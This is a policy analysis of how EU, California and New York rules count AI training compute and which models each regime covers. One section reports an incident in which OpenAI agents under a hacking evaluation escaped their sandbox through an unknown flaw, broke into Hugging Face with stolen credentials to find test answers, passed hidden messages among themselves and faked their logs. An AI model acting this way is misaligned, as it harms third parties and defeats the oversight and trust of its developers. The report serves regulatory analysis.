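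The better reading of California's statute is that both generating answers and updating the model count. The statute refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, and a developer can't do reinforcement learning of this kind without generating answers. A developer could argue that only the updates train the model and that generating answers merely prepares the material. This argument is weak, but the act contains no definition that would settle the question for a company whose coverage depended on it.

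The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a reward model but don't mention the compute used to run it when grading outputs. Under the general rule, that compute should count, since the scores shape the final model. The 2025 study reaches the same conclusion for auxiliary models whose parameters stay fixed.

### Synthetic data

The Commission requires developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including samples they discard, unless the data is publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because it may be indistinguishable from other public data.

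The Commission's outside experts had advised leaving reusable synthetic data out of the total altogether. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that such data resembles any other dataset, that a developer can use it for many models, and that auditors can't easily tell which model produced it. The study also objects that filtering removes any fixed relation between the data and the compute used to generate it, since one developer may generate ten answers to keep one and another may generate a hundred. Counting the discarded samples answers that objection in principle, but the developer then needs records of data it deleted. The study acknowledges that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation as counting toward the total, which made its proposal hard to adopt in full.

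The annex has no rule for dividing a dataset's compute among the models trained on it, so each model's total would presumably include the full amount. If a developer uses 2×10^24 FLOP to produce a private dataset and trains five models on it, the dataset would add 10^25 FLOP across the five totals, five times what the developer used to produce it.

The compute used to generate data with another company's model is even harder to estimate. A developer that buys answers through an online service can see how many tokens it received, but usually not how many parameters the model has or how many drafts it produced internally. Generating each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so if the developer can only guess the number of parameters to within a factor of three, its compute estimate is uncertain by the same factor.

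A developer might also train on answers that its chatbot originally generated for paying customers. Generating those answers took compute that the developer would have used anyway. The preamble refers to activities *intended* to enhance capabilities, which suggests that this compute does not count toward the total, but the Commission's wording on private synthetic data suggests that it does. The guidelines do not resolve this.

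The California and New York laws don't mention synthetic data. The computing power used to generate it arguably counts, because "shall include" leaves the list open and generating data for a model is part of training it. But the developer generates the data before training on it, much as it might clean or filter text from the web, and few people would call that training. California's legislature also had the EU text available, which names "synthetic data generation", and didn't use those words. The argument against counting seems somewhat stronger, but neither is strong enough for a developer to rely on without legal advice.

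### Distillation and merging

When a developer distils a "teacher" model into a "student", the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, even if the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. If the teacher took 5×10^25 FLOP to train and the student took 2×10^24, the teacher's 5×10^25 doesn't count toward the student's total. The exclusion covers only the teacher's training. If the developer runs the teacher to generate private training data, the developer must count that compute as synthetic data generation.

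This exclusion is probably the largest gap between compute and capability in the EU's count, but it has a practical reason. According to the study, nobody can reliably work out how much of a teacher model's training compute its answers pass on. Counting all of it would put even a tiny student model above 10^25 FLOP whenever its teacher was.

According to the National Law Review, the earlier version of New York's RAISE Act separately covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. At the $2 an hour and 16-bit rate used earlier, $5 million buys about 3.6×10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold. Cooley reports that the March 2026 amendment deleted this provision.

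That deletion makes it unlikely that a New York court would add a teacher's training compute to the student's total. It is weaker evidence about whether the compute used to run the teacher counts, because the old provision covered distilled models as a separate category and never specified how to count the compute behind them.

Merging combines the parameters of two or more models into one, for example by averaging them. The Commission requires developers to include the compute used to train the component models. They must also include the compute used to produce any existing weights they start from. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 7×10^24 FLOP, makes two copies, trains each for another 2×10^24 on different data and merges them. Counting the shared pre-training once gives a total of 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, although each copy alone would be at 9×10^24.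 The study recommends counting a shared base only once, which is sensible, but the annex doesn't spell this out.

The study would have been more lenient towards a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing ones. It asks whether ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each should become a single model of 10^26, and recommends using the largest component's compute instead of the sum. It concedes that a developer could hide compute this way, by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule closes that route at the cost of overstating some models, because merging tends to add less capability than the summed compute would suggest. The state definitions refer to "the original training run" in the singular, which fits a merged model with several original runs poorly. (The treatment of one firm that modifies another's model is a separate matter, which a later section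 covers.)

### Failed runs and overhead

Large training projects lose some of their compute to crashes and failed experiments. The Commission excludes from the total any compute that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research or failed attempts to generate synthetic data. This exclusion covers runs that the developer abandons and deletes.

An abandoned run counts, however, if the developer reuses its weights to start the next one. The annex has no example of a crash, but its general rule probably applies in the same way. Developers save copies of the parameters at intervals and restart from the latest copy after a crash. Compute used up to that copy would count because it contributed to the final model, but compute used between the copy and the crash would not, because that work was lost.

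The state laws don't explicitly exclude failed runs, but the natural reading is that a discarded run doesn't count, because it did not train the model that the company eventually released.

The EU guidelines also let developers leave out repeated calculations. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again when it needs them. Recalculating all of them adds about two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, or up to a third. California's act refers simply to the "quantity of computing power" used and doesn't exclude this repetition. A run that comes to 8×10^25 FLOP under the formula could involve 1.07×10^26 operations on the actual chips, so a literal count would make the model a frontier model. A court might well reject that count, since the repetition adds nothing to the model.

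### One training budget, counted four ways

A hypothetical developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 2.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, of which 2 × 10^25 goes to generating answers and 0.5 × 10^25 to updates. This four-to-one split corresponds to twelve generated tokens for each one used in training. The developer uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate private synthetic data and 3 × 10^25 on failed runs whose results it discards.

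| Item | Spent | EU | California, updates only | California, all reinforcement learning | California, also synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Private synthetic data | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Failed runs | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
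| **Total (×10^25 FLOP)** | **13.5** | **10.5** | **6.5** | **8.5** | **10.5** |

In the EU, pre-training alone puts the model far above 10^25 FLOP, so the result is the same whichever other items the developer counts. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, or 10 in these units. The developer is below it at 6.5 or 8.5 and above it at 10.5, so its status depends on whether synthetic data counts, which the statute doesn't mention.

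The total under California law is most likely 8.5×10^25 FLOP, because "reinforcement learning" naturally covers generating the answers and the case for counting synthetic data is weaker. At that total, the model is not a frontier model. Counting failed runs would raise the total to 11.5×10^25 FLOP and make it a frontier model, but that inclusion is the hardest to defend.

A developer with revenue below $500 million could publish the basic transparency report to be safe, but a larger company would risk more. California's act exempts good-faith statements from its ban on misleading claims, but it does not protect a company that miscounts its compute and fails to publish a required document.

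New York may settle the question sooner because its regulator can write rules, and Cooley notes that California's regulator has no similar power. A New York rule could probably specify whether synthetic data counts without changing the 10^26 figure. The two states might then count compute differently under the same statutory wording.

### A budget near the EU threshold

A smaller developer spends 7×10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1.5×10^24 on reinforcement learning and 2.5×10^24 on private synthetic data. Its EU total is

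7 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 11 × 10^24 = 1.1×10^25 FLOP

The EU presumption of systemic risk applies. If the developer had used public synthetic data that took the same compute to generate, its total would be 8.5×10^24 FLOP and the presumption would not apply, even though the two models could be equally capable. The difference doesn't matter under California's law, because even the higher total is about a ninth of the threshold.

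A developer could also use the exclusion for public data to lower its count by publishing data that it generated itself. On a literal reading, the smaller developer could release its synthetic dataset and remove 2.5×10^24 FLOP from its count. That much compute costs about $3.5 million at the $2 an hour and 16-bit rate used earlier. The annex does not specify who must have made the data or when it must have become public. But the Commission's reason for the exclusion, that developers may be unable to tell such data from other public data, hardly applies to a company that made the data itself. The company would also give competitors a dataset that it presumably thought worth keeping, and the Commission could still designate its model.

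At 8.5×10^24 FLOP, the developer would also have little room for later improvements. Under the guidelines, developers that expect to stay below the threshold should monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle. More than 1.5×10^24 FLOP of further training would take this model past 10^25 and require a notification.

### How exact the count must be

The Commission allows a margin of 30% either side of the reported figure, so a developer that reports 8×10^24 FLOP could have used anything from 5.6×10^24 to 1.04×10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.43×10^25, the true total could be on either side of the EU threshold. Yet a notification must give the figure to two significant digits, which suggests more precision than the margin allows.

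The margin is a standard of accuracy, so developers can't use it to lower their totals deliberately. In the smaller budget, a developer that left out its private synthetic data would report 8.5×10^24 against a true total of 1.1×10^25. The error would be 29% of the reported figure, just inside the margin. But the developer could not honestly call 8.5×10^24 its best estimate because, under the guidelines, it must count the missing item. Developers must also document their assumptions and uncertainties, so the AI Office should be able to see the omission if it asks for the records.

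Whether developers estimate compute from the model's design or from chip use can affect the total as much as the permitted error. *Training Compute Thresholds* compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with wide variation. One method might therefore put a model at 8×10^24 FLOP and the other at 1.12×10^25. The paper proposed that developers report both figures and that regulators use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), here about 9.5×10^24. It also proposed exempting minor techniques from detailed tracking if together they accounted for less than 20% of the total. The Commission adopted neither proposal.

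Chip logs record all the work a cluster did, including evaluations and failed experiments, so a developer that relies on them must separate out whatever the guidelines exclude. It must also use the right utilisation rate for each stage, because chips usually achieve a smaller share of their peak speed when generating text than in pre-training. Applying the pre-training rate to both would overstate the total.

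California and New York specify neither a margin of error nor a method for estimating compute. Their definitions depend on whether the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the larger budget, an estimate of 8.5×10^25 with a 30% error could mean a true total of up to 1.1×10^26, so a developer that knew exactly which items to include could still be unsure whether the law applied.

The state laws count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't stay under the threshold by training with integer arithmetic. The EU Act refers only to floating-point operations, and the Commission's instruction to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision", leaves some doubt about whether integer operations count.

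This could matter if developers adopt designs such as BitNet, which replaces much of the usual multiplication with simpler operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests, based on the energy each operation uses, that the six in the 6 × P × D formula might fall to as little as 0.16 for such models. A run that would normally count as 10^26 FLOP would then count as 2.7×10^24, well below both thresholds. But the Commission counts all operations equally, so a saving in energy alone should not reduce the total.

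### Why the differences are growing

When pre-training took nearly all the compute, these questions hardly affected the result. The 2025 study estimates that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 405B took about 3.5×10^23 FLOP, or about 1% of the 3.8×10^25 spent on pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, it puts the share of post-training (everything after pre-training) at about 20%. The first figure covers only one kind of post-training, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but they still point to a large shift. The study says its authors would probably not have predicted this a year earlier.

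Most developers don't publish how they divide their compute. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current shares may well be higher because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models for reasoning and long tasks. The compute used to generate synthetic data is even harder to measure. UltraFeedback, a public dataset that developers use to teach models which answers people prefer, drew on 17 different models, many of them closed models whose compute nobody outside the companies knows.

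If a share *s* of the broad total counts on a broad reading but not on a narrow one, the broad total is 1/(1 − *s*) times the narrow total. A model whose broad total lies between 10^26 and 10^26/(1 − *s*) FLOP is then a frontier model on the broad reading but not on the narrow one. This range widens as *s* grows.

| Disputed share of the broad total | Broad total exceeds narrow total by | Broad totals for which the reading decides coverage |
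|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.00 to 1.01×10^26 |
| 20% | 25% | 1.00 to 1.25×10^26 |
| 38% (the larger budget above) | 62% | 1.00 to 1.62×10^26 |
| 50% | 100% | 1.00 to 2.00×10^26 |

Every law counts the compute used for parameter updates, so that part of post-training is not in dispute. The disputed part is mostly the compute used to generate text for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which grows when developers generate more candidates for each one they keep. Some forms of post-training add almost nothing to any count. For Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, the study puts training on pairs of better and worse answers at about 5×10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4×10^25 for the original model. That is too little to affect whether the model crosses a threshold under any plausible reading of the laws.

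According to the study, each definition of cumulative compute also gives developers a reason to favour techniques it doesn't count. In the EU, the clearest candidates are distillation from a teacher model whose training doesn't count and the use of public synthetic data. In California and New York, a developer close to 10^26 FLOP could shift compute from pre-training to generating private synthetic data and argue that the statute doesn't count it. On that reading, a developer that used 9×10^25 FLOP for training and 3×10^25 for data generation would report 9×10^25 in California and 1.2×10^26 in the EU.

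## Which models fall under one regime and not the other

Outsiders can't carry out these counts for most models, because developers rarely publish the inputs. The fullest public list comes from Epoch AI, which estimates training compute from published specifications, hardware and test results. The mid-2025 list has 33 models that Epoch AI believes took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Of the 25 with a numerical estimate, 23 fall between the EU and US thresholds. The other two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. The remaining eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI placed them above 10^25 based on their performance and their developers' hardware.

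| Model | Developer | Estimate (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6×10^26 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5×10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4×10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8×10^25 | High precision |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8×10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.4×10^25 | Low precision |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5×10^25 | High precision |
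| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 2.1×10^25 | Low precision |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1×10^25 | High precision |

The count of two models above the US threshold is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold. Grok-3 is the only model on the list clearly above it.

### How wrong the estimates can be

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch AI can calculate the training compute directly. For many closed models, it estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to performance on each benchmark, finds the compute that matches the model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from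 1.1 to 5.

An error of that size can put a model in the wrong group. In the test, the method estimated 1.5×10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9×10^24. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 3.6×10^25 FLOP. If that were off by a factor of five in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.2×10^24, below both thresholds, to 1.8×10^26, above both. The method also tends to overestimate the compute used for newer models, which need less of it to reach a given score. Epoch AI lists another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP, but it can't rule out that they are above it.

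GPT-4.5 was probably above 10^26 FLOP, although the list puts it at 6.4×10^25. In a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At the 16-bit rate and 40% utilisation used earlier, the two low figures give 1.2×10^26 FLOP and the two high ones 5.7×10^26. Even with the two low figures, a total of 6.4×10^25 would require utilisation of only about 21%. Epoch AI considers its evidence on the cluster better than its evidence on the FLOP total.

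### GPT-5 and the models that did more with less

GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model after GPT-4.5, probably fell back below the US threshold. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in compute to reinforcement learning and other post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers of language models spent some 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training by doing more post-training. OpenAI applied these techniques to a smaller model than GPT-4.5 because using them at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could manage under competitive pressure.

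Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The new techniques could match it with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, about a ninth of the total. If OpenAI achieved the whole saving, GPT-5 would have taken only about 6×10^25 FLOP, even using the high estimate of 5.7×10^26 for GPT-4.5. This figure is rough because the example shows what the techniques allow and isn't an estimate of GPT-5 itself. The figure also leaves out experiments, on which OpenAI probably spent more than before.

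GPT-5 was typical in this respect. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. GPT-4 used about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, so most of these models were below about 6.3×10^25 FLOP. The very largest models didn't always perform best. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more compute than that but didn't clearly outperform its rivals. Epoch AI expected the trend to reverse with GPT-6, which it predicted would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

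### Chinese models

Several Chinese models on the list are above the EU threshold, but none is close to the American one. The largest, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, used 3.6×10^25 FLOP. The open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, used less compute. Epoch AI gives 1.0×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, 3.0×10^24 for Qwen-2 and 7.9×10^24 for Qwen-2.5 72B.

These models are old, and the leading Chinese models of 2026 are much stronger. Alibaba increased its training compute 2.6-fold from Qwen-2 to Qwen-2.5, and another 27% would have taken it past 10^25 FLOP. But a model trained on 36 trillion tokens reaches 10^25 only if it uses about 46 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts designs keep that number low. A leading Chinese open-weight model could therefore be on either side of the EU threshold.

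### The forecasts

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast that 103 to 306 foundation models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (90% intervals). *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, May 2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one for the later date. Epoch AI counted each new base model once, so DeepSeek-V3 and the R1 model built from it were one entry. A regulator that counted each release as a separate model would get a higher number.

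The forecast for 10^25 still looks reasonable. Developers produced the 33 models on Epoch AI's list in a little over two years, about 15 a year. Reaching even 103 by the end of 2028 would take about 20 a year from mid-2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, which suggests that the pace has picked up enough.

The forecasts for 10^26 look too high, at least in the short run. Epoch AI's projection assumed that the compute of the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, after about 5×10^26 FLOP of training. At that growth rate, the largest run a year later would have taken about 2.3×10^27 FLOP. Yet Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run in a summary that links to polling data from July 2026. Companies may have done larger runs in secret, so this is weak evidence that growth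 stopped. But reaching 30 models above 10^26 by January 2027 would have required several developers to each release a steady stream of them, and one leading developer has now revealed that most of its releases were smaller.

If fewer models exceed 10^26 FLOP than forecast, the gap between the EU and US laws also matters more. A model that was expected to exceed 10^26 FLOP but used somewhat less falls between the two thresholds, where only the EU's heavier rules apply.

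### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took considerably less. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research. The Chinese technology outlets 机器之心 and IT之家 reported the post in detail, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) respectively.

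The same day, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives the company's figures for pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit its own pace. Compute would still matter a great deal, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

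The article also includes scores for OpenAI's o3 (149) and GPT-4.5 (137) on Anthropic's internal version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI lists o3 among the models that took less than three times GPT-4's compute, and estimates from hardware evidence that GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 FLOP. If both estimates are right, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored higher.

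McCandlish gave no total for any particular model, and "most" allows for exceptions. In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. That guess puts Opus 4.5 to 4.8 below the threshold. Nesov had earlier estimated 3×10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series, but lowered the pre-training compute estimate about fourfold after the disclosure. Outside estimates of Claude's compute should therefore have wide error bars.

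McCandlish also didn't describe a full accounting method. According to backslashN, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. That removes the largest doubt, but it's still unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate synthetic data, which California's law doesn't mention and the European Commission includes.

California adds later training to the original run, so it also matters whether the figure covers one run or all the training Anthropic did on a model. Nesov infers from the published loss curves that Anthropic and OpenAI probably both make new versions by continuing to pre-train existing models. Such a version could be a frontier model under California's law even if no single run exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

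Anthropic has an interest in the question because it has argued since June 2026 for a US threshold of 10^25 for large developers. But IT之家 reports that McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Publishing the information also puts Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Both points make the statement more credible. McCandlish's expectation also implies that at least some Claude models are between 10^25 and 10^26, since lowering the threshold would otherwise bring none of them in. The EU's systemic-risk duties apply to those models if Anthropic offers them there, but California's rules on frontier models don't.

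### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how it happened. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to gain wider access, and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with an internet connection. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in with stolen credentials.

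The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped it before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. According to OpenAI, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. Mission Local reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another hidden messages and that some had faked parts of their activity logs. METR also found that about 1,200 agents discovered the message board and 700 joined the attack.

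California's law did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency services office testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He was referring to the incident threshold, which is separate from the compute threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish instead argued that reliance on 10^26 FLOP alone had left the incident outside regulation.

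The law covers an incident only if it involves a frontier model and is of a kind that the law lists. Most of the listed kinds require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and the accounts of the hack include none of these.

Deception is the only kind of incident listed in the law that could have applied, since agents that fake their own logs are deceiving the developer. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking, although KQED reads the exception as covering it. There was therefore a serious argument for reporting the incident as deception, but the state evidently didn't accept it. A spokesperson for the emergency services office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

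The state's reading of the definition of harm was therefore enough to exclude the incident. The compute threshold may also have excluded it, depending on how much compute OpenAI used for the models involved, which AI companies usually keep secret. OpenAI could be a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5 or a later model, but that wouldn't make a smaller model a frontier model. McCandlish says Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so the statement about Hugging Face is weak evidence about OpenAI's models.

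The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) suggest that the state's review in November 2026 covers both barriers. Wider incident reporting would address the definition of harm, and baseline standards for all AI companies would reach developers below the compute threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 without widening incident reporting would have left the hack unreported.

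Legislators had chosen both limits. A California Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists excluding models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed SB 53 in response to its opponents. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. But SB 1047 had the same compute threshold for new models and also a cost condition. He is right only if at least one of OpenAI's models met both conditions or qualified under the bill's separate rule on fine-tuning.

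### Models that US law covers and EU law may not

The unreleased OpenAI model also shows that California's law can apply where the EU's does not. California's duties depend on training, so they can apply to a company that never sells the model, whereas the EU's depend on placing the model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time.

Companies now hold back some of their strongest models from release for months. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released. Kaplan confirmed that Anthropic was already using its strongest unreleased model internally. In November, OpenAI also had an unreleased model with a lower pre-training loss than its best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

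California's SB 53 covers such a model if training it took more than 10^26 FLOP. According to the Legislature's summary of the law, large developers must send the state assessments of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" of frontier models. Smaller frontier developers don't have this duty.

The EU position is less clear. The AI Act's preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and people's rights are not affected. A model that only helps researchers analyse experiments probably meets this test. One that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot may not, because the company might not be able to offer the chatbot without it. A model that produces training data for a product falls between these cases. The Commission would count the compute used to generate private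 data toward the product's total, but that doesn't make the internal model subject to the Act's duties.

The exemption matters most for models a company never plans to offer in the EU, because the duty to notify the Commission can otherwise apply long before release.

An internal model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP could fall outside the heavier rules in both California and the EU. California would not treat it as a frontier model, and the EU might regard its use as purely internal. Anthropic has not published compute totals for its three unreleased models, so they could be below or above that threshold. If Kaplan is right that developers can stay at the frontier below 10^26 FLOP, some of the world's most capable models could be outside both sets of rules for their first months.

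The EU's duties on models do not apply while a model is unavailable in the EU. A large enough developer that trained a model with 3×10^26 FLOP and licensed it only to American customers would therefore be subject to California's law in full, but not to those EU duties.

The EU also gives older models more time. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 all came out before the 2025 cutoff. If their developers offered them in the EU before the cutoff, the duties do not apply to these models until August 2027, whereas California's law has covered frontier models since January 2026. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, so it does not qualify for the extra time.

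The same transition applies to the intermediate models on Epoch AI's list, which were all released before August 2025 or not at all. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o are above the EU threshold, but for now their developers don't have to follow the EU's systemic-risk duties or California's frontier rules for these models. The models that only the EU currently covers are newer, and include GPT-5 and probably many of the 2026 Claude models.

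### The four combinations

The table shows which rules apply in December 2026, when California's law is the only one of the three state laws in force. "EU" means the duties for models with systemic risk, and "California" means the rules for frontier models.

| Covered by | Typical case | Examples | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and California | Above 10^26 and offered in the EU since August 2025 | Fable 5.2, if Nesov's guess about its compute is right | Anthropic has not published a total for the model |
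| EU only | Between 10^25 and 10^26 and offered in the EU since August 2025 | GPT-5, probably; many Claude models of 2026 | Estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more |
| California only | Above 10^26, but still in the EU's transition period, used only internally or never offered in the EU | Grok-3 and Grok 4, until August 2027 | How far the EU's exemption for internal use extends |
| Neither | Below 10^25 without a Commission designation or high-impact capabilities; or below 10^26 and either in the transition period or used only internally | Qwen-2.5 72B; Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, until August 2027 | Whether companies' strongest internal models belong here |

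## Whether training abroad or withholding a model changes the obligations

A developer cannot avoid its EU duties by training a model in another country, because those duties depend on where it offers the model. Training elsewhere also does very little to reduce its duties in California or New York. Keeping a model out of the EU avoids the EU duties, but the developer must also stop its customers from bringing the model in. Meta and the Chinese company Tencent have both withheld models from European users, though probably not because of the compute threshold.

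### Training abroad and selling in the EU

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act calls this company the model's provider, and its definition of a provider doesn't mention where the model was trained. A model counts as placed on the market when it is first released in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it is free. The European Commission's guidelines give examples that include a download from a public repository, a copy installed on a customer's machines, a chatbot on a website, and access through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model.

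Suppose an American company trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP in the United Arab Emirates and sells API access in Germany. It has the same systemic-risk duties as if it had trained the model in Germany. Because it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint an authorised representative there before placing the model on the EU market. Open-source developers are exempt from this requirement unless their model has systemic risk, so a foreign open-source developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP must appoint a representative as well as meet the systemic-risk duties.

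Hiring a foreign laboratory to do the training doesn't let a company avoid the obligations either. Under the guidelines, a company that has a model developed on its behalf and places it on the market is the provider. A developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider.

Conversely, a company that trains a model in France and sells it only in the United States has not placed it on the EU market, unless it also uses the model internally in a way that counts as doing so. The duties on models therefore give developers no reason to move their data centres out of Europe.

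### Training elsewhere and serving California or New York

California's act defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) doesn't specify where the person must be or where the training must happen. The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, also without specifying where. Read literally, the act covers a company in Singapore that trained a model with 2×10^26 operations and sold it only in Asia.

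California could hardly enforce the act that far, because its courts can only hear a case against a company that has some connection with the state. Baker Botts expects California to apply the act to companies that sell AI products there, as it does with its other laws (*California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models*, 2025). On that view, a developer that serves California users can't avoid the act by training abroad.

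Blocking California users wouldn't exempt a company based in the state from the act. *California Dreaming*, by the Singapore law firm TSMP, notes that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are all based there. Each would have to move its headquarters and operations and give up its California customers before it could plausibly argue that the state had no authority over it. A Texas company that blocked California users would have a better case, but it would have to rely on the US Constitution, because the act's definitions would still cover it.

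Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the state's act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...". A developer that trains its model elsewhere but has customers in New York still meets this condition, because it has deployed the model there in part. An earlier version of the act had the same clause, which PYMNTS describes as a wide jurisdictional net in its summary of an analysis of that version by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

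The act doesn't define "operating", which could cover a model that someone downloads and runs in Manhattan, even if the developer never meant to serve New York. If so, a developer that publishes its model's weights has almost no way to stay outside the act. A developer that keeps its weights private could stay outside it by training outside New York and blocking users there, but it would lose all its customers in the state.

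### Constitutional limits on the state laws

The main legal doubt about the states' reach comes from the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts have drawn from Congress's power over trade between the states. It bars states from discriminating against that trade or burdening it unduly. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* finds that none of the significant state AI laws treats in-state and out-of-state businesses differently. The two remaining possible objections are that a law burdens interstate trade too heavily or that it regulates conduct outside the state.

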